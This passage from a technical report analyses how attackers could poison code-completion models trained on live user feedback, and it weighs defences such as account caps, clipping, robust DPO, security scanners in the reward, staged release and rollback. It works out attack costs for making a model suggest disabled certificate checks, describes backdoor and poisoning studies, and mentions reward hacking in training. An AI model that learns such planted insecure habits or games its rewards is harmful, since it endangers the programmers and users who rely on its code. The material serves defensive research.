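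An alarm that goes off with every release is not very useful when everyone knows the model is changing. A customer would learn more by repeatedly testing the model on a fixed set of its own contexts. If it sent the same 200 contexts involving web requests each day, a rise in disabled certificate checks from 2% to 10% would show up as an increase from about 4 completions to about 20. The customer also knows the names of its internal libraries and can include them in the test, which the company that trains the model cannot easily do.

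### Gaps that records would close

Many of these problems come from missing records, which a company could start to keep without changing how it trains.

| What the auditor wants to know | What records could provide | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint wrote a suggestion | A checkpoint number for each suggestion, and the saved weights | Very little |
| Which feedback shaped it | The context, suggestion and reward for each reaction | How to divide responsibility among many small updates |
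| Who supplied that feedback | A pseudonym for each account | Which of those users were dishonest |
| Whether a test result still applies | Version numbers and test results for every release | How the newest checkpoint behaves in situations nobody has tested |
| Whether a secret trigger exists | Past checkpoints to examine once somebody suspects one | What the trigger is |

Secret triggers are a problem for fixed models too, but evidence about a fixed model accumulates. If customers, researchers and the developer run 300,000 tests between them over three months, all the results concern the same weights. With online training, each update makes earlier results less relevant, so evidence from slow work such as a security review is always out of date. The company cannot fix this with better records. It would have to release updates less often, or show that updates between reviews could change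 the model only within narrow limits.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's rules for systems that keep learning after release apply only to high-risk systems. Article 15(4) requires developers of such systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs through feedback loops. Article 15(5) requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

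A company could therefore describe its training process and the limits on its results just once, then release thousands of checkpoints without another assessment. A backdoor would presumably fall outside the planned changes and require a new assessment, but that assessment would happen only if somebody found the backdoor.

These rules generally do not apply to a coding assistant. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Helping programmers write code is not on the list. An employer that used an assistant's records to evaluate its programmers might bring that use under the employment rules, but this would not make ordinary completion high-risk. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing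 them.

The Act's rules for *general-purpose AI models* are more relevant. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, unless its abilities are too narrow. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each training token, which puts JetBrains' completion model Mellum, with four billion parameters and about 4 trillion tokens, almost exactly at the threshold. The large models behind coding agents are well above it, but a small completion model could be below it or too specialised to count.

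Under the guidelines, a provider's later training is part of the same model's life, so a new checkpoint is not legally a new model. A company that retrains someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only when its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. A single two-hour update would use far less than that.

Providers must keep technical documentation up to date and publish a summary of their training data. In the Commission's template for the summary, providers state whether they trained on data from users' interactions. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the voluntary code of practice agree to document updated versions and keep earlier documentation for ten years after the model's release. None of this requires providers to keep every checkpoint or the feedback used to train it.

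The code's safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. xAI signed this chapter in 2025 but not the one on transparency. Signatories must update their risk report when a change seriously undermines their reasons for considering the model safe enough, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. A provider that trains on new data also normally updates the public summary every six months, or sooner if an important change requires it. On a two-hour cycle, Tab would go through about 2,200 checkpoints in six months.

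## Defences and what each one costs

EU law leaves companies largely free to decide how to protect a coding assistant from false feedback. A company can limit each account's influence, change how the model learns from feedback, check the suggested code separately, or slow the release of new checkpoints. Each of these defences has drawbacks for honest users, and people who work with rare libraries often lose the most.

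### Limits on accounts

A company could train only on feedback from accounts that cost something to create, such as paid subscriptions or accounts with a verified phone number. At Copilot's price of about $100 a year, 54 accounts would cost an attacker about $5,400. That might deter a vandal, but not somebody who hopes to break into payment systems. An attacker can also buy or steal accounts with a genuine history. This defence also stops the model from adapting to students and others who use the free version.

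Limiting how many reactions count from each account forces the attacker to open more accounts. In the earlier example, with 1,000 honest reactions a day and a 5% accept rate, the attacker needs 267 false acceptances, which three busy accounts can supply. If the company counts at most five reactions per account in one kind of context, the attacker needs 54 accounts.

This assumes that the cap removes no honest feedback. If the 1,000 honest reactions come from 40 people who give 25 each, the cap leaves only 200 reactions. The attacker then needs 54 false acceptances, which takes 11 accounts. A cap therefore protects rare libraries less, because fewer honest people use them.

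The company also has to decide how broadly to define a kind of context. If the definition is narrow, an attacker can restart the count by renaming a function. But if it covers all Python web code, a web developer may reach the limit by mid-morning. No published experiment appears to have tested such caps on a live code model.

### Clipping each user's effect on the weights

The company can avoid defining contexts by limiting how far each user moves the weights. For each user j, the training software adds up the pushes from all that user's reactions in a batch:

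uⱼ = Σ R(sᵢ, aᵢ) ∇log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

If the length of this vector exceeds a limit S, the software shrinks it to that length:

ūⱼ = uⱼ · min(1, S/‖uⱼ‖)

The software then averages these vectors over the N users in the batch. One account can contribute at most S/N to the average, and m accounts at most mS/N, however many suggestions they accept.

Clipping limits the size of a user's push on the weights but does not spread it evenly across contexts. Suppose each reaction pushes the weights by one unit, and reactions to unrelated code push in perpendicular directions. An honest programmer reacts to 100 unrelated pieces of code in a day, one of which uses the attacker's chosen library. The combined push has length √100, or 10. If the clipping limit S is 5, the software halves the whole push, including the part for the library, which falls to half a unit.

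An attacker who accepts the insecure line five times and does nothing else produces a push of length 5, which needs no clipping. In the library's context, that attacker counts as much as ten honest users. Without clipping, an attacker who accepted the line 100 times would count as much as 100 honest users. Clipping helps a great deal in this example, but an attacker who concentrates on one context still has an advantage over people doing ordinary work.

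The limit also applies to each update separately, so an attacker gets a new allowance in the next cycle. Any change already made to the model affects what honest users see and react to.

Clipping is one of the two main steps in a common way of achieving *user-level differential privacy*, which limits how much anyone can learn from a trained model about one person's data. The other step is to add random noise to the total. Let D and D′ be two sets of feedback that differ only in one user's contribution. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible trained models,

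P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

The set O could contain every model that disables certificate checks in payment code. Suppose training without the attacker's account would produce such a model 1% of the time. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding that account can raise the chance to at most about 2.7%.

This protection weakens quickly against groups of accounts. For m accounts, the multiplier e^ε becomes e^(mε), so ten accounts raise it to about 22,000, which offers no protection. To keep the limit at 2.7% for ten accounts, the company would need an ε of 0.1, and therefore much more noise. The guarantee also weakens with each update that uses the same person's feedback, and Tab makes at least twelve updates a day.

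The noise is the same size however many people share a preference, so the model can still learn common habits but may fail to learn what a rare library's users want. More careful mathematics cannot remove this limitation, because 54 hostile accounts can imitate a preference that 54 honest people might hold.

### Weighting feedback by trust

A company could also give more weight to feedback from accounts with a long record of ordinary work. If a new account's feedback counts for a tenth as much, the attacker in the example needs 2,667 false acceptances, or 534 new accounts making five each. A patient attacker could instead run scripts that do harmless work for months before the attack. Honest newcomers would have little influence until they had built up a record.

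Agreement with other users is a poor measure of a user's trustworthiness, because a security specialist who rejects insecure lines that most people accept would look unreliable. The company could instead rely on developers it has vetted, but few of them would use any particular rare library.

It may be more useful to look for accounts that behave alike, such as a dozen opened in the same week that all accept the same unusual line. The detectors that Sun and colleagues tested performed little better than chance, but they examined only code, not the accounts behind it. Checking accounts this way therefore remains largely untested for code models.

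### Learning despite false preferences

Some training methods are designed to tolerate false feedback without identifying who gave it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* considers a stored set of comparisons in which an attacker has reversed up to K answers. It assumes a *log-linear* policy, which scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features and converts the scores into probabilities. Under this assumption, the trainer can calculate how much reversing each comparison would shift the gradient, even without knowing which answers are false.

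The *Trim-K* method deletes the K comparisons with the largest possible shifts. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. The researchers tested both on 160,000 comparisons from a public collection, 48,000 of them reversed. They measured how far each resulting policy diverged from one trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference.

When the attacker reversed the comparisons with the largest shifts, ordinary DPO diverged by 0.155. Trim-K reduced this to 0.018 and the softer version to 0.064. This test favoured Trim-K because the attacker reversed the comparisons that it deletes. Trim-K helped less against an attack that aimed for a particular policy. Adding it to a version of DPO that already penalised drifting from the starting model reduced divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118.

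The researchers describe reversing 30% of the data as a severe stress test. When they reversed less, the lost data and the drift penalty could do more harm than the attack. The company also has to set K in advance. If K is too low, the guarantee fails, and if too high, the method discards more honest feedback than necessary.

In their earlier study of attacks on stored preferences, Yang and colleagues prove that an attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) reversals to reach a target policy exactly, where g† is the gradient of the clean training objective at that policy and β is a setting in DPO. The reasoning is similar to that behind clipping. Each reversal shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so a large shift takes many reversals.

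Theorems of this kind do not remove the problem of narrow contexts. Trim-K's guarantee divides the possible error in the average gradient by a number that reflects how well the data covers every direction in which the policy can change. With 267 false labels among 40 million, that possible error is tiny. But if only 1,000 labels concern the attacker's library, the data contains little information about how the policy should change there, so the divisor is tiny too. The resulting bound again depends roughly on the ratio of 267 to 1,000.

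*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a setting closer to a live product. The learner acts, receives one yes-or-no comparison with a fixed reference, and updates its estimate of the reward. An attacker can reverse up to C answers. The learner weights each answer by min(1, χ/u), where u measures the learner's uncertainty about that kind of behaviour and χ is a chosen limit. It sets this weight before the answer arrives, so the false answers together can distort the estimate by at most χC on the method's own scale.

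In simulations of 6,000 rounds with 20 reversed answers, each policy was judged by its average result in the worst fifth of cases, to avoid rare bad outcomes. When the learner knew how its actions affected the environment, its average *regret*, the total shortfall compared with the best policy, was between 2,603 and 2,700 across four attacks. A version that allowed for false answers but did not weight them had about twice as much regret.

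A learner that ignored the attack could have even lower regret because it explored less cautiously, but it risked becoming confident in a false estimate. With 80 reversed answers, the true reward fell outside its range of plausible values at some point in every trial.

Neither defence directly covers feedback from accepted and rejected suggestions. Trim-K needs pairs of responses, while a live completion model receives one reaction to one suggestion, as in RLinf's reproduction. Ni and Lai's setting fits better, since accepting a suggestion could count as preferring it to no suggestion. But they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, whereas Tab's training changes a neural network directly.

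Both methods also need a reliable limit on the number of false answers, as does the robust algorithm for online preferences discussed earlier. Twenty out of 6,000 is 0.33%, far below the 21% that an attacker might supply in one rare context. A method that gives less weight to unfamiliar behaviour also gives less weight to honest users of a rare library.

### Checking the code as well as the reaction

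A company can also stop treating acceptance as sufficient evidence of quality. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns +0.75 only if it passes a security scanner, and otherwise earns −0.25, as though the user had rejected it. If the scanner catches a flaw with probability d and users accept the suggestion with probability q, its average reward is

q(1 − d) − 0.25.

If the scanner catches the flaw more than 75% of the time, the suggestion gets a lower reward than making no suggestion, even if everybody accepts it. If the scanner catches it 50% of the time, the attacker needs 900 false acceptances for every 1,000 honest reactions, compared with 267 without a scanner. A 1% false alarm rate would raise the threshold for safe suggestions only from 25% to about 25.3%.

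Real scanners are less predictable than this calculation suggests. A rule for `verify=False)` will catch nearly every ordinary use, but the same scanner may never detect a missing permission check on an invoice page. Training could then move the model towards flaws that the scanner misses and users accept. False alarms are uneven too. Programmers testing against a private server may have a good reason to disable the certificate check, and they would lose a useful suggestion.

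The company should penalise flagged suggestions rather than discard them. If it discarded them, as Cursor mistakenly did with Composer's broken tool calls, the attacker could still reject the safe alternatives, making them rarer and the insecure line more common.

Tests can replace users' opinions as the source of reward when the task is a whole feature. For some of Composer 2.5's training, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working codebase, and Composer then had to rebuild it. The project's existing tests determined the reward. Users' opinions can't affect the reward in such training, but Cursor says that creating these tasks at scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking. If a company ran the tests in each user's own project, a hostile user could write tests that reward bad code.

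A language model can judge fragments that are too short to test. Copilot's inline model already gets most of its reward this way. The judge needs to be independent of user feedback, because a judge trained on the same accepted completions could learn the same bad habit. An attacker might also try to mislead it with a comment saying a security team has approved an insecure setting. Honest users lose some influence over the model whenever the judge's preferences replace theirs.

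A company can test whether a source of rewards is reliable by giving it examples with known faults. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea for services that let customers supply their own reward function. It showed that an attack through Tinker, a commercial training service, could remove a model's safety training for as little as $20.

Huang and colleagues' defence mixes harmful responses, as bait, with the model's own responses before the customer's software scores them. If the bait receives a higher average reward than the model's responses, the service reverses the reward during training. An attacker can respond by giving the highest-scoring responses a reward of zero, but this also penalises some of the harmful answers the attacker wanted to encourage. In the researchers' analysis, the defence misses at most about 30% of cases when the attacker does this.

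Testing programmers by showing them deliberately insecure code would work badly. It would endanger honest users, some of whom would accept the code, and an attacker interested in one library could react normally to everything else. A company could instead test its own scanner and judge by checking before each update that known insecure code still receives a low reward.

### Whether automatic rewards remove the attack

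Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that training with automatically checked rewards is essentially robust to poisoned preferences. They mean GRPO with rewards set by fixed rules. Since no outsider supplies preference labels, there are none for an attacker to corrupt. The argument assumes that one trusted company runs the training, so it does not cover Blagoev and colleagues' attack through untrusted participants.

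The claim is correct about labels, but an attacker who can choose the training tasks does not need to change them. Each of Guo and colleagues' poisoned prompts combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request. Examples in the prompt showed that a model refusing the harmful request should stop before answering the ordinary problem. A model that refused therefore earned no reward, while one that complied could still earn it by solving the problem. The checker scored the ordinary answer correctly and never examined the harmful one.

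Automatic rewards would stop a Tab user from voting for insecure code, but not from choosing the context. A company could prevent that too by training only on tasks its staff select, though the model would then learn less from what users do. It could also check for the harm, since the attack works only if the checker doesn't test for what the attacker wants.

Repairing the model afterwards may be harder. Guo and colleagues tested two backdoor defences on a three-billion-parameter model. When the backdoor was planted by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, one defence cut the attack success rate from 78.8% to 28.5% and the other cut it to 23.5%. When the backdoor was planted by reinforcement learning, they cut the rate only from 68.9% to 57.0% and 61.0%, respectively.

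Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs lengthy instructions, which are easier to detect than a short trigger. They tested only whether the model complied with harmful requests, so it's unclear whether the method could teach a completion model to insert a security flaw into ordinary code.

Defending each stage of training separately can leave another gap. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both the examples that taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests and the preferences used for DPO. Poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples had no effect if the preferences were clean. Poisoning 1.5% of the preferences alone produced the bad behaviour on 92.8% of test prompts with the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preferences raised that to 100%. With a separate reward model, neither attack worked alone, but the two together worked in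 larger models.

An attacker could try a similar combination on Tab by planting an invented package name in public code, then accepting the name whenever Tab suggests it. The planted code could make Tab suggest the name often enough for the attacker to reward it. No one appears to have published an experiment testing this on a completion model, but the possibility is a good reason to test the final model as well as each source of data.

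### Staged release and rollback

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new checkpoint to a small share of users before everybody else. This limits the damage from an obvious fault but is unlikely to reveal a rare one. Under the earlier illustrative figures, 1% of Tab's users would see about 33,000 suggestions from a new checkpoint in two hours. A fault that affected 1 in 100,000 suggestions would probably not appear in that time.

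A small first stage also reduces feedback on the new checkpoint a hundredfold. If users can volunteer for early versions, an attacker could join the early group. In the earlier example, 1% of the library's honest feedback is 10 reactions a day, and three false acceptances would outweigh them. The company should choose the early group at random or keep its feedback out of training.

If a fault does reach users, the company can restore an older checkpoint. Storing the weights is cheap, as the earlier estimate showed, but going back can discard much useful learning. If an attack ran from March to June, the February checkpoint would lack four months of honest feedback. The company could try to remove the attacker's feedback and replay the rest, but users gave that feedback in response to other checkpoints, so it would no longer be on-policy.

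The company could instead keep the current model and train the fault out. The evidence that this works is mixed. In a three-stage experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, a round of clean DPO largely suppressed an earlier backdoor, and later poisoning of the reward model did not revive it. But in Sun and colleagues' experiments, two of the three backdoors planted at the highest poisoning rate survived four clean batches. Restoring old weights is more reliable if the company knows when the attack began.

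### Delay and stale data

A company could also hold feedback for a day before training on it. This gives staff time to investigate suspicious accounts and lets the software check whether users kept the code they accepted. An attacker can keep the bad line in a file to pass that check, so the delay is useful mainly if the company also examines accounts or scans the code.

If training continues during the wait, every hour of delay makes the data staler. Feedback held for a day is about 12 checkpoints old with a two-hour cycle and about five checkpoints old with Composer's five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues warn that stale data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

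Suppose users dislike a suggestion, and three updates would make it appropriately rare. With a delay of 12 checkpoints, the software makes about 12 updates based on complaints about the old behaviour before it receives any feedback on the first correction. By then, the suggestion may have almost disappeared, even where users wanted it.

Reweighting old data reduces this problem. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, training still worked with answers 32 versions old. Tab's feedback would be that old after 64 hours. But each of Tab's updates may change the model more than the small updates in that experiment did, so the result does not show that such a delay would be harmless.

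The company would also have to calculate probabilities very accurately, because small errors compound across the tokens in a suggestion. If each token's log probability were off by 0.01 in the same direction, the ratio for a 50-token suggestion would be wrong by a factor of about 1.65.

*RLAX* (2025) describes a training system that reduces such errors by recalculating the probabilities to match the software that generated the answers. It improved a 32-billion-parameter model's results on programming contests by 12.8% in just under 13 hours on 1,024 of Google's AI chips. A problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. This shows that training on somewhat old data can work on a large scale, but the system did not use feedback from live users.

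A company can avoid stale data altogether if it stops updating the model while it inspects the feedback. It could collect reactions to one checkpoint for two hours, keep that checkpoint in use for another 22 while staff and software examine the reactions, and then make one update. The feedback would be on-policy, but Tab would make one update a day instead of at least 12. The model would take longer to adapt to a new version of a library, and honest users' rejections would take longer to correct a bad update. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain thought Tab's cycle could be much faster.

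### Which defences companies have confirmed

Cursor's own descriptions are the most relevant evidence because it has publicly confirmed training on live users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues mention tests before release, A/B tests and monitoring of Composer's behaviour as ways to maintain quality, but do not discuss hostile feedback.

Cursor's data policy, as ConductAtlas captured it in September 2026, also mentions "abuse detectors" that can cause prompts and conversations to be stored for investigation. It does not specify whether these are designed to detect false acceptances. Cursor may have had defences that it kept private, since publishing an exact account limit would help attackers stay below it.

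| Defence | Public confirmation |
|---|---|
| Account caps, clipping for each user or trust weights | None in Cursor's descriptions of Tab and Composer |
| Robust preference learning | None in those descriptions |
| Independently checked rewards | Copilot's inline model uses a language model and a compilation check; Composer 2.5 used tests on artificial tasks |
| Security scanner in the reward | None in Cursor's or GitHub's descriptions |
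| Tests before release | Composer and Copilot |
| Trial with some users before wider release | Copilot and Zed; Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5 |
| Rollback or a deliberate delay before using feedback | None in Cursor's descriptions |
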